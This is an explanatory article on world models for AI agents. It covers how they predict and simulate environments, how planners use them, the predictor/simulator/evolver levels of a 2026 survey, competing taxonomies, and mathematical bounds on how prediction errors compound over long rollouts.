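# World models for AI agents: predicting, simulating and revising an environment, and how their use is governed

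## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is a learned, or partly learned, model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. It takes a description of the environment's current state and an action, and forecasts the next state. An agent, meaning a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, can use these forecasts to estimate what an action would do before taking it. Engineers build world models for robot arms, self-driving cars, programs that operate websites, and scientific work such as weather prediction.

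People use the term "world model" loosely. Chang (2026), in *What are AI 'world models'*, called it one of the hottest buzzwords in AI and found little consensus on what a world model should ultimately look like. Two large surveys from the same year define world models by what they do and leave open how engineers build them. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, take the core function to be predicting the next state from the current state and an action. They sort models into three levels, according to whether they forecast one step, play out whole plans or revise themselves. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, apply a stricter standard to robots. They count a generator of realistic video as a world model only if its predicted futures change appropriately when the robot's action changes. That seems the right test for agents, since a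 forecast that stays the same whatever the agent does cannot help it choose an action.

The idea began in psychology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it. An engineer, for example, can design a bridge in thought and expect it to bear a train, without building several to see which collapse. The model need not look like the thing it imitates (Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers), and Craik expected every model to break down somewhere because it differs from its original. The machine-learning version dates from about 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, could learn to predict an agent's observations, and that the agent could train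 on those predictions. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, also planned with a learned model, so it is hard to credit a single inventor. Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) joined learning, planning and acting in one system, and allowed for the learned model often being wrong.

### A robot arm and a cup

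Suppose a robot arm must move a cup across a table with a box in the way. The environment is everything the arm's actions can affect or that can affect their outcome: the cup, the table, the box and, for practical purposes, the arm's own joints. The state is a complete description of that environment at one moment, including the cup's position and weight, how full it is and how slippery its sides are. An action is something the arm can do next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. A transition is the change from one state to the next that follows an action.

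The arm receives only camera pictures, not the state itself. Each picture is an observation, which shows the near side of the cup but not its weight. Two cups that differ only in friction can look identical in the pictures, but the same squeeze can hold one and drop the other. Chu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a robot keeps dropping an object while its planner keeps predicting success, because the model's estimate of friction for smooth cylinders is wrong.

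The standard formal description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Its central line is

$$x_{t+1} \sim T(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(o_t \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. The first half means that the next state follows from the present state and the action, with some randomness, according to a rule $T$. The second half means that the observation depends on the state through another rule, $O$. The agent sees the observations and picks the actions, but it cannot see $x_t$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The full definition adds a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

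Because the agent cannot observe the true state directly, it uses a latent state, a compressed internal description that a neural network computes from the observations and actions so far. This history can provide evidence that no single picture contains. For example, if the gripper brushed the cup a moment ago and the cup slid, the agent can infer something about friction. The world model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding that prediction back in with a second action gives a forecast two steps ahead, and repeating this gives a rollout, a predicted sequence of future states. Any error in the first prediction is fed back in too, so a model that predicts single steps well can still produce poor rollouts.

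### What would happen, and what to do

A rollout contains no decision. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the planner, which compares rollouts against a goal. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, explain the usual procedure with almost the same example, a person who sets a cup down on a table while avoiding nearby objects, and who imagines several movements before picking one. For the robot, the user supplies a picture of the cup in its final place. A network called the encoder turns both the current picture and the goal picture into latent states. The planner then samples many candidate action sequences, the world model rolls each one forward $H$ steps, and the planner gives each a cost,

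$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2,$$

which is the squared distance between the latent state where the rollout ends and the latent state of the goal. It keeps the cheapest candidates, samples new ones in their neighbourhood and repeats. In tasks that need replanning, the arm carries out only the first part of the winning sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues introduced a well-known system of this type in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* describes an arm that reaches, grasps, and picks up and places objects in new surroundings, after the model had trained on 62 hours of robot data. *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes* (2026) describes a set-up in which the planner samples 800 candidate actions, keeps the best ten and resamples around them, repeating this for ten rounds, or 8,000 forecasts for one movement.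 The planner forecasts only one step ahead. This limits the arm with the box in its way, because a detour that first takes the cup further from the goal will score badly at every step until it is nearly finished. Finding the detour requires longer rollouts that are still accurate, or a goal picture for each leg of the route.

Some agents skip the search and use a policy, a learned rule that maps observations directly to actions. *Four Logged Interactions* also tests a controller of this kind, a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) that reads the positions of the object and gripper from the picture and writes out the next action. Such a policy can work without a world model, though a world model may have helped to train it.

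Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and they want the two kept apart because their faults need different fixes. Suppose the arm knocks the cup over. The model may have wrongly forecast that the cup would stay upright. Or it may have forecast the fall correctly, and the planner chose the movement anyway because its objective measured where the cup ended up and ignored whether it was standing. More robot data might fix the first fault but would not fix the second.

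Keeping the parts separate also lets an engineer replace one of them. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a robot that puts cans in a basket combines a vision-language model that plans, a world model, and the controller that came with the arm. The developers adapted the world model to the new scene with ten recordings of failed attempts, and it then correctly simulated the handling of a purple can that was not in them. How a planner scores outcomes may also matter a good deal. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 85 successes in 100 trials on a real arm with a learned score, against 60 for a baseline that used plain distance to the goal. The two systems also differed in how their predictors learned, so the scoring may not account for the whole gap.

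The world model and the planner have separate roles, but software often blurs the line between them. Hou and colleagues describe a trend towards single networks that output both the predicted future and the next action. Such a network may work very well, but when it knocks over the cup, it is harder to tell whether the prediction or the choice of action was at fault. A world model can also exist without a planner, and Chu and colleagues give a weather emulator as an example.

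### Looking ahead, training and testing

Comparing rollouts just before acting, as described above, is one of three main uses of a world model. Its drawback is that it takes time. According to Chu and colleagues, a robot's control loop usually allows less than a tenth of a second, whereas an agent working on a website can often wait several seconds.

A second use of a world model is to train a policy inside it before the agent goes into service. This normally relies on reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts, receives a reward that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Learning this way usually takes a great many trials. On a real robot arm, each failed trial may mean a broken cup and a person to reset the table, and Hou and colleagues list slowness, expense and danger among the reasons to practise elsewhere. The world model can replace the real environment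 during training by returning an imagined observation after each action and, in some systems, also the reward and a signal that the attempt is over. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside its own world model and then moved it to the real environment.

A very small experiment already showed the saving in real experience. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton had a Dyna system learn to find its way through a maze on a six-by-nine grid, with a reward only at the exit. After each real step, the system took a fixed number of imagined steps in the model it was learning. With 100 imagined steps per real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip. With none, it improved much more slowly, because the first trip teaches only that the last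 square before the exit is a good place to be, and each further trip extends that knowledge by about one square. With imagined steps, the knowledge spread almost back to the start during the second trip.

Sutton also closed the maze's short route with a barrier after 1,000 steps. The original system then earned almost no more reward, while two variants with a different learning rule found the longer route after about 800 steps. A policy trained in a model learns the model's errors and outdated information. Hou and colleagues describe several recent robot systems that address this by alternating between training the policy in the model and correcting the model with data from the policy's attempts on the real robot.

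The third use is to test a policy before release. An engineer with two versions of the cup-moving policy can run both inside the world model from hundreds of starting positions, including some too risky to set up on a real table, and compare how often each succeeds. Hou and colleagues point to a test of Google's Gemini Robotics policies in a video simulator, which covered unfamiliar conditions and checked for unsafe behaviour. Testing is more demanding on the model than looking ahead, because a policy running inside the model gets no corrections from the real table, whereas a planner gets them regularly if it takes a new picture after every movement.

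Researchers can measure how well simulated results match real ones. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 between success in simulation and success in the real world, depending on how the model represented video (1 would be perfect agreement). Even the upper figure leaves about half of the variation in real success unexplained, and the comparison covered only three policies and one training run per model. These results are enough to help an engineer decide which version to try first on the real arm, but they give little support for skipping the real trial.

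### Simulators, networks and programs

The oldest way to forecast what the cup will do is a hand-written simulator. A physics engine contains equations for gravity, contact and friction, and given the right masses and shapes, the simulated cup will not sink through the table. An entirely hand-written simulator does the same job as a world model and often serves as the standard for checking learned models, but it is not a world model in the sense used here because none of it is learned. Somebody must supply the equations and measurements, and the computation grows with the number of objects in the scene. Some systems combine the two approaches by training a neural network to correct the hand-written physics.

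Neural world models learn the transitions from recordings. One family, which includes LaLa-World, predicts only latent states. LaLa-World is trained to reduce the squared difference between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder computes from the picture that actually came next, so it doesn't have to draw the cup. Another family predicts video frames, which a person can watch and which preserve detail about shape and contact, but planning with them is slower. In a matched comparison, Song and colleagues found that LaLa-World planned 13.9 times faster than a video-generating model, with about equal success. Good pictures can also be physically wrong, as in Chu and colleagues' example of a visually smooth rollout in which a falling cup passes through a solid table. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats frames as a partial and indirect view of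 the world, so predicting them well doesn't guarantee that the model has the underlying state right.

For an agent that works on a computer, the environment consists of text and program state, and a language model can serve as the world model. Given the current web page and a proposed click, it describes the page that should follow. In a conversation, it predicts the next message, such as whether a customer who threatens to cancel will accept a discount. The web page prediction is easier to check because someone can click the button on a test copy of the site, while a customer's reply may depend on beliefs and moods that don't appear in the conversation.

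A world model can also be program code. The system writes explicit rules, such as one stating that a gripper already holding a cup cannot pick up a second, instead of storing what it has learned in millions of numerical weights. Hou and colleagues describe a related group of symbolic models, which predict changes in the relations between objects, such as a cup moving from the table to the gripper. A planner uses these predictions to search for a sequence of skills. An engineer can read and correct an explicit rule, which is rarely possible with a single weight in a neural network. But some properties, such as the friction of a wet cup, are much harder to capture in a short rule than the fact that a gripper is full.

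## The three capability levels and the four kinds of rules they are tested against

Chu and colleagues define three levels of capability for world models: predictor, simulator and evolver. For a robot arm carrying a cup past a box, a predictor forecasts the result of the next small movement. A simulator forecasts whole movements well enough to compare routes. If the arm keeps dropping one kind of cup, an evolver finds the error in the world model and corrects it. Chu and colleagues also sort environments by the rules that a valid forecast must obey, which may be physical, digital, social or scientific.

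The levels describe which capability an agent is using at a given moment, so a single robot can use all three. It may work at level 1 while its fingers close on a cup, at level 2 while it compares routes, and at level 3 only after repeated failures that replanning does not fix. According to the survey, the levels also build on each other, because a simulator applies a predictor at every step and an evolver runs its simulator whenever it looks for evidence. Each level has entry conditions, which matter more than the labels because a model can fail to meet them.

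### Level 1: predicting one step

Chu and colleagues build a predictor from up to four operators, each a learned function. The Greek subscripts below stand for the numbers adjusted during training.

- State inference, $q_\phi(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t-1})$, computes the latent state $z_t$ from the agent's observations and actions so far.
- Forward dynamics, $p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next latent state once the agent has taken action $a_t$.
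- The observation decoder, $p_\psi(o_t \mid z_t)$, turns a latent state back into a picture. Developers use it as a training signal and to inspect what the latent state contains.
- Inverse dynamics, $\pi_\eta(a_t \mid z_{t-1}, z_t)$, works backwards from two successive latent states to the action that probably came between them.

Forward dynamics is the core, and many good models lack one or more of the others. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no decoder and plans entirely on latent states. Inverse dynamics is mostly a training aid. In one project that Chu and colleagues describe, researchers trained an inverse model on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known actions. They then used it to label a much larger collection of internet gameplay videos without recorded actions, and trained a policy on the result. The approach works badly where several actions have the same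 effect. For example, a heavy cup stays put whether the gripper presses lightly against it or merely touches it.

A predictor only has to be accurate for one step or a few, in situations like those it trained on. Chu and colleagues compare it to David Hume's account of causation, in which an observer records that one event regularly follows another without establishing why. They apply the label broadly enough that their table of level 1 methods includes DINOv2, an image encoder that predicts no transitions and is better described as a component of a world model than as a complete one.

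### Level 2: rollouts good enough to compare plans

A simulator has to answer a longer question, which Chu and colleagues write as

$$\hat{p}(\tau \mid z_0, a_{1:H}, c), \qquad \tau = (z_1, \ldots, z_H).$$

Suppose the agent starts in latent state $z_0$ and takes the $H$ actions $a_1$ to $a_H$ in an environment with rules $c$. The simulator gives the probability of each possible sequence $\tau$ of future states. The hat on the $p$ means that this probability is an approximation composed from many single steps.

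To count as a simulator, the model must meet three conditions. Its rollouts must stay usable as the number of steps grows (long-horizon coherence). Changing an action must change the predicted future in the right direction (intervention sensitivity). Predicted futures must obey the rules of the environment (constraint consistency).

A model can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. For example, a model might respond to every change of action in the right direction and never predict anything impossible, but underestimate each push by two millimetres. After thirty pushes, it places the cup six centimetres from its real position. The predicted spot is physically possible but may be on the wrong side of the box, so the model fails only on coherence. Chu and colleagues mark GenCast, a DeepMind weather model, as coherent and consistent with the rules but not sensitive to interventions,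 which is unsurprising because it takes no actions as input. They mark GAIA-1, which generates driving video in response to control signals, as coherent and sensitive but not consistent with physical rules.

Improving a model on one condition can make it worse on another. For example, a strict correction that moves every forecast back towards a stable arrangement of objects may also erase the difference between a gentle push and a hard one.

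None of the conditions sets a numerical threshold. The number of steps over which a rollout must stay usable depends on the planner that uses it, so a model can be a simulator for putting a cup on a shelf but only a predictor for clearing a whole kitchen. It seems best to read "level 2" as short for "level 2 for this task, over this many steps". Chu and colleagues also mention calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right, but they leave it out of the entry conditions. This omission matters for an agent that has to weigh a small chance of breaking something.

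The conditions sometimes test the planner instead of the model. For digital environments, Chu and colleagues describe sensitivity as an unexpected pop-up or timeout leading to an appropriate new plan. But the planner makes the new plan, so a model could forecast the effect of the pop-up perfectly and still fail the test because the planner responded badly.

### Four kinds of rules

What counts as a valid forecast depends on the environment. Chu and colleagues place the four kinds of rules on a diagram with two axes, which amount to whether people can write the rule down and whether they can observe a breach.

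| Kind of rule | Can someone write it down? | Can someone observe a breach? | Example of a breach in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Mostly, as equations for motion and contact | Usually, by comparing the forecast with a physics engine | A cup passes through a table |
| Digital | Yes, the program itself is the rule | Usually, by running the program | A call to a function that does not exist succeeds |
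| Social | In part; many norms are unwritten, and they change | Often only indirectly, because beliefs and intentions are hidden | Someone breaks a promise and nobody reacts |
| Scientific | Not fully in advance; researchers have to discover it | Through experiments and measurements | A molecule takes a shape that cannot exist |

Physical and scientific rules both concern nature, and the line between them depends on what people know. An engineer can check a predicted collision against known equations, but a chemist may have to make a compound to learn whether a prediction about it was right. A rule could therefore move from the scientific group to the physical one as a science matures. Weather falls between the two, because forecasters know a good deal about the physics of air but still cannot fully describe what happens in a cloud.

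The answers in the table are also less secure than they look. Physical breaches are immediately detectable when a forecast consists of positions and speeds, but much less so in video. A viewer will notice a cup sinking through a table, but probably not a cup that slows down slightly too early. Chu and colleagues call physical breaches immediately detectable because reference solutions exist, though they accept elsewhere that rule consistency is difficult to verify from rendered frames.

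Digital rules have a similar weakness. A web page can look the same before and after a payment fails, because the change happened in a database on the server, and other users may be editing the same data at the same time. The survey's basic description leaves out both problems by treating software as a machine whose every transition someone can check. Chu and colleagues list them as open problems and report that no existing world model for code tracks probabilities over such hidden server states.

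Social rules also differ in that beliefs about a social situation can change it. If enough customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, it may fail as a result. Another difference is that social rules state what people should do, which is only a rough guide to what they will do.

Many real tasks combine several kinds of rules. A self-driving car has to respect vehicle dynamics and also anticipate pedestrians, and a forecast of how a pedestrian will react to a swerve is useless if the car can't physically make that swerve. CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, has to deal with trust between players as well as the formal rules of the board. The classification can also be arbitrary. Chu and colleagues classify MuZero under physical rules, although the rules of chess, one of its best-known games, are as fully written down as any program.

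### What a rule term does to a forecast

To show how rules enter a rollout, Chu and colleagues write the probability of a future as the product of its steps multiplied by a compatibility term:

$$\hat{p}(\tau \mid z_0, a_{1:H}, c) \;\propto\; \phi_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{H} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t).$$

Chaining the steps of a level 1 model together gives the product. The term $\phi_c(\tau)$ scores how well the whole future fits the rules $c$. In the strictest version, it equals 1 for a future that obeys them and 0 for one that does not. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. Because $\phi_c$ depends on the whole future, it can detect a breach that shows only across several steps, such as a cup that vanishes behind the box and never reappears.

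Suppose the arm takes two actions: it lowers the cup, then opens the gripper. The model allows three futures.

| Future | Lower the cup | Open the gripper | Product | $\phi_c$ | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup passes through the table | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The cup reaches the table and stands | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The cup reaches the table and tips over | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

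Excluding the impossible future leaves 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.6 and 0.4.

These figures look like an ordinary forecast and don't show that the model had put half its probability on something that cannot happen. Starting values of 0.998 for the impossible outcome and 0.0012 and 0.0008 for the other two would also give 0.6 and 0.4, although a model with those values predicts the behaviour of tables very badly. A developer who rescales should therefore report the discarded share next to the forecast as a warning.

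Rescaling by dividing by 0.5 also assumes that the cups that "fell through" would have stood or tipped in the same proportions as the rest. But the model might predict that a cup falls through mainly when the arm lowers it too fast, and lowering it too fast might make a real cup tip over. If all the cups that "fell through" would have tipped, the true chance of tipping is 0.7, not 0.4.

The problem gets worse when a planner compares actions, because the rescaling happens separately for each plan. Suppose a slow route around the box succeeds with probability 0.9 and never involves a breach. For a fast route straight at the box, the model assigns probability 0.98 to the cup passing through the cardboard and 0.02 to the cup clearing it and arriving safely. Discarding the breach and rescaling raises the fast route's success probability to 1, so the planner picks it. This is model exploitation,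 in which a planner chooses an action that scores well only because the world model is wrong about it, and here it is caused by the step meant to enforce the rules. A planner could avoid this by rejecting any plan for which a large share of the probability was discarded.

Social norms raise a different difficulty because people sometimes break them. Suppose a car's world model forecasts, correctly, that an approaching driver will stop at a red light with probability 0.97 and run it with probability 0.03. If a developer treats the traffic rule as a strict constraint, the forecast excludes the chance that the driver runs the light, and the junction looks perfectly safe. The constraint has removed the event the car most needs to prepare for, whereas the exclusion in the cup example removed something that could not happen.

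Chu and colleagues suggest a milder term for promises, which gives a future a low score if someone breaks a promise without any explanation, renegotiation or sanction. Suppose a supplier will deliver on time with probability 0.7, deliver late and pay compensation with probability 0.2, and deliver late without consequences with probability 0.1. Excluding every broken promise would make on-time delivery certain. Excluding only the breach without consequences gives about 0.78 for on-time delivery and 0.22 for late delivery with compensation. That is closer to the true probabilities but still too optimistic. For social environments, it is probably better to let the model learn how often people break a norm and what follows. The planner can then determine whether the agent itself may break one.

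### Level 3: revising the model

An evolver changes its own world model in response to evidence. Chu and colleagues describe a loop of four stages:

$$\mathcal{M}_t \to a_t \to o_t \to d_t \to \mathcal{M}_{t+1}.$$

The four arrows stand for design, execute, observe and reflect, in that order. The loop starts from $\mathcal{M}_t$, the current world model and its supporting parts. The system designs an experiment $a_t$, runs it to get a raw outcome $o_t$, distils the outcome into evidence $d_t$, and uses the evidence to produce the revised model $\mathcal{M}_{t+1}$.

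The robot keeps dropping smooth cups because its model has the wrong friction estimate. In the design stage, it plans a set of low lifts over a cushion, using smooth and rough cups and three grip strengths. It executes the lifts and observes how far each cup slips. In the reflect stage, it uses the slips to work out which part of the model is wrong, corrects the friction estimate for smooth cylinders and stores the correction. It should also run a regression test to check that the update has not broken something that worked before, such as its handling of paper cups.

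Deciding what to correct is often the difficult part. A dropped cup might result from a wrong friction estimate, a worn gripper pad or a wrong distance reading from the camera. Chu and colleagues connect this to a point associated with the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which one is wrong. A good experiment narrows the possibilities. If rough cups slip too, the gripper pad becomes a more likely cause than the smoothness of the cup.

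The size of the revision depends on the failure. A small mismatch may need only a temporary adjustment during the task. If the mismatch persists, the system should change the model's learned parameters. Sometimes no parameter values will fix the problem. If the cup is half full and the water sloshes, no value for friction will predict when the cup will slip, because the model has no variable for moving liquid. Chu and colleagues call extending the model to cover what it lacks hypothesis-space expansion. They consider it the hardest kind of revision because the model cannot express the right explanation, and they argue that it may require symbolic models, whose rules are written out explicitly.

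The paper's definition of level 3 is less settled than the loop suggests, because it gives two different lists of conditions. The first, in the opening definitions, requires diagnosis from replayable evidence, fixes that persist as reusable parts of the system, and regression tests to validate each update, with a way to undo it. The second, in the later chapter on evolvers, requires the system to design experiments that test what it is uncertain about, carry them out itself, and revise its beliefs when the results conflict with them.

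A system can satisfy either list of conditions without satisfying the other. For example, a company's software might log every cup its fleet of robots drops, trace the causes each night, retrain the model and release the update only if it passes regression tests. This meets the conditions in the opening definitions but not those in the later chapter, because the software never designs an experiment. A laboratory robot could meet the later chapter's conditions by choosing its own experiments and updating a statistical model after each one. If it had no regression tests and no way to undo an update, it would lack the validation that the definitions require. The difference matters for oversight because only the list in the definitions includes a safeguard against harmful updates.

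Chu and colleagues partly combine the two when they add that, besides running the loop, a system must make updates that persist and pass regression checks. On that stricter reading, an evolver gathers evidence about its own failures and makes lasting, checked changes to its world model. This definition is more useful than the looser one, though fewer systems will meet it.

The claim that each level includes the one below it is also open to doubt. CAMEO, one of the survey's main examples of level 3, is a materials laboratory system that predicts which crystal structure a mixture will form, makes and measures the mixture, and updates its model. The prediction seems to go from ingredients to result in a single step, with no long rollout in which small errors could build up. If so, CAMEO revises a predictor without first having a simulator. Self-revision may be better understood as a separate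 ability that a developer can add to either a predictor or a simulator.

### Examples that miss the conditions

The survey's tables do not always follow its definitions. Chu and colleagues list Sora, OpenAI's video generator, among their "anchor systems" for level 2, but in the same row they mark it as failing both intervention sensitivity and constraint consistency. They write that a model that ignores changes of action or violates the rules of its domain is better understood as level 1 with strong local prediction, which would put Sora at level 1.

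Of the 27 systems listed under level 2 for physical environments, 19 fail at least one of the three conditions. Four of these, including Sora, fail two conditions, and the other fifteen fail only constraint consistency. At level 3, seven of the 22 systems in the table also lack a required stage, reflect, in which the model is revised. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the level 3 table includes partial loops. But its columns cover only the four stages of the loop, so it does not show which systems check their updates before adopting them.

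Listing a system under a level is therefore weak evidence that it has reached that level. The scheme is still useful, because the individual ticks and crosses show that physical world models fail most often on the rules.

### Other ways to sort world models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung covers which things tend to occur together, the middle rung covers what happens if someone acts, and the top rung covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Chu and colleagues match level 2 to the middle rung.

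An example shows why the rungs matter for world models. Suppose a human operator has recorded 200 lifts, half with wet cups and half with dry ones. The operator can feel the difference and grips 90 of the wet cups hard, but only 10 of the dry ones. Wet cups slip 30% of the time under a hard grip and 60% under a gentle one. Dry cups never slip under a hard grip and slip 10% of the time under a gentle one. A hard grip is therefore better for both kinds. But the recordings contain 27 slips in 100 hard grips and only 15 in 100 gentle grips, because the operator mostly used the hard grip on wet cups, which slip more. A predictor without data on wetness will therefore predict fewer slips for gentle grips. It will be accurate on new recordings of the same operator, but a robot that relies on it to choose a grip will choose the worse one. Over an even mix of cups, 15% would slip if the robot always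 gripped hard and 35% if it always gripped gently.

So accuracy on recorded data cannot establish intervention sensitivity. Testing for it requires varying the actions independently of the circumstances and observing the results. The example also shows that Pearl's rungs and the survey's levels measure different things. "What will a harder grip do now?" is on Pearl's middle rung, but it belongs to level 1 because it concerns only the next step.

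Pearl's top rung has no clear place among the level 2 conditions. Chu and colleagues use the word "counterfactual" for changing a planned action, which is still Pearl's middle rung. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense is about how an actual past event would have gone differently, for example whether a cup that slipped would have held under a harder grip. The answer has to take into account that the cup was probably wet, given that it slipped. An evolver needs this kind of reasoning to diagnose its failures, but a model could pass all three level 2 tests without being able to do it.

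*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts video generators into four generations. It treats a video generator as a combination of a world model that computes the next internal state and a renderer that turns that state into a picture. Ziqi Huang and Ziwei Liu worked on both this paper and the survey by Chu and colleagues, which describes the two papers' schemes as complementary.

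The four generations emphasise, in order, faithfulness, interactiveness, planning and stochasticity. Yue and colleagues illustrate them with a person making coffee. A first-generation model shows a few frames of water pouring. A second-generation model follows a short command such as "grab the cup", but does not keep track of the larger task. A third-generation model responds in real time to "make a cup of coffee" and keeps the kitchen layout stable. A fourth-generation model, which they present as a vision for the future, carries out the whole procedure, and over repeated runs, hot water occasionally spills on the table.

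The most advanced model described by Yue and colleagues includes rare events, from kitchen accidents to earthquakes and financial crises, at realistic rates. Chu and colleagues treat transitions as random from level 1 onwards, but none of their entry conditions requires a model to get rare outcomes, such as the spilled water, right. A simulator in which water never spills could pass all three tests for level 2 and still be a poor place to train a robot that handles boiling water. On the other hand, the four generations of Yue and colleagues have no stage for a model that revises itself. Their use of "planning" can also confuse readers, because it mostly means simulating how a scene develops over a long task, not choosing actions.

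*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, sorts models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, such as video frames for people to look at. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physical properties that a program can compute with. A planner outputs actions. For example, a renderer draws a cup from any angle, a simulator works out what happens when something pushes it, and a planner directs a hand to pick it up.

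This classification by output helps when choosing a product, since an architect and a robot controller need different outputs, but it does not show how reliable the output is. World Labs warns that generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale, or surfaces that cut through each other, which leads to nonsensical physics. A system that produced such geometry would be a simulator by output but would fail constraint consistency. Chu and colleagues would call a video model a simulator if its rollouts met all three conditions, while World Labs would call it a renderer. World Labs also counts planners as world models, whereas Chu and colleagues keep the two apart.

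World Labs argues that simulators matter most. This view suits its business, since its product Marble generates 3D scenes along with collision surfaces for physics engines. The company also expects the three types to merge, because rendering a cup, predicting its fall and grasping it require much of the same knowledge. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists a release that fits this expectation, Atlas, which the company introduced in September 2026 and calls an "omni world model".

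A scale from Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese company Shengshu Technology and a professor at Tsinghua University, can cause a more practical confusion because it uses the same labels. According to 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Zhu's five levels are generating a world (L1), interacting with it (L2), acting in it (L3), being an autonomous agent in it (L4) and organising it (L5). Zhu calls L1 the foundation and expects the later levels to come more easily once it works. Shengshu sells video generation, which is L1 on this scale, and has developed a model for robots, which is at a higher level.

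The article gives no tests for entry to any of the five levels, so it is hard to say how a system would fail one. An "L3" model on Zhu's scale controls a robot, and it could fit the name of that level without being able to revise itself. On the scale of Chu and colleagues, the same robot might be running on a level 1 predictor. A buyer or regulator who reads that a product has reached L3 therefore needs to know which scale is meant.

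The closest match to the conditions for level 2 comes from industry. According to *世界模型变天了*, an article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), Baidu proposed five criteria in November 2026 when it presented Apollo World, its simulator for self-driving cars. Causality and interactivity are thresholds, while physical accuracy, persistence over long runs, and real-time speed count as improvements. Interactivity is close to intervention sensitivity, since the simulated traffic has to react when the car does something different. Persistence covers much of long-horizon coherence, and physical accuracy overlaps with constraint consistency, though Baidu frames it as whether skills learned in simulation still work on the road. The causality criterion is weaker than Pearl's, since it requires only that the model predict the future from the present.

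The survey by Chu and colleagues would not count a model as a simulator if it drifts or breaks physical rules, whereas Baidu's ranking treats persistence and accuracy as desirable but optional once the model reacts to the car. The survey's stricter standard seems right for a system meant to test the safety of driverless cars. 钛媒体 points out that Baidu is the only source of evidence that Apollo World meets even Baidu's own criteria.

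## What the mathematics says about prediction errors and planning

Small errors in single forecasts accumulate over a rollout, and a short calculation puts a limit on how large the total error can become.

### From one-step errors to long rollouts

Suppose an agent carries out a fixed plan of $H$ steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step. A world model predicts the states that the plan will lead to, and the reward for each state is known. As long as the model's predictions have matched reality, the chance that the next one is wrong is at most $e$. In a random environment, $e$ limits the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a cup slips 30% of the time and the model predicts 29%, that share is 0.01.

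A rollout that has diverged from reality by step $t$ must have gone wrong in at least one of the first $t$ steps, and the chance of that is at most $te$. Until it diverges, it predicts the right rewards. Afterwards, each predicted reward can be off by at most 1. The expected error in the reward at step $t$ is therefore at most $te$, and adding up all $H$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} te = \frac{eH(H+1)}{2}.$$

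With $e = 0.01$ and $H = 50$, this limit is 12.75 out of a possible 50. A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right can therefore misestimate a plan's total reward by about a quarter of the maximum. Over 100 steps, the limit is 50.5 out of 100, or about half.

The calculation only works if $e$ is the error rate in the states the plan visits. Developers usually measure errors on recorded data, which may come from quite different behaviour. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) explains when the error on recorded data limits the error along the plan. If no state appears more than ten times as often in the plan as in the recordings, an average error of 1% on the recordings guarantees an average error of at most 10% along the plan. There is no such guarantee if the plan enters states that the recordings never include.

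The bound is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how much an agent has to explore. The usual form has no fixed number of steps. Instead, it discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the plan's length. In the notation used here, the error in a plan's value is at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.98$ and $e = 0.01$, this limit is 24.5 out of a possible 50.

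In both forms the total error grows with the square of the plan's length, so the error as a share of the possible reward grows in proportion to the length. Jiang calls this the best one can hope for in general from data on single steps. The same growth in error applies to many methods that use no world model, so it is not evidence that world models are especially prone to compounding error.

### Why the bound can be loose

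Adding up $te$ overstates the possible error for long plans. With $e = 0.01$ and $t = 200$, it gives an impossible 200% chance of divergence. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead use the probability that the rollout is still right after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-e)^t$. Their method lowers the limit for the 50-step plan from 12.75 to 10.9. For a 200-step plan, it lowers the limit from 201, which is more than the plan could earn, to about 114.

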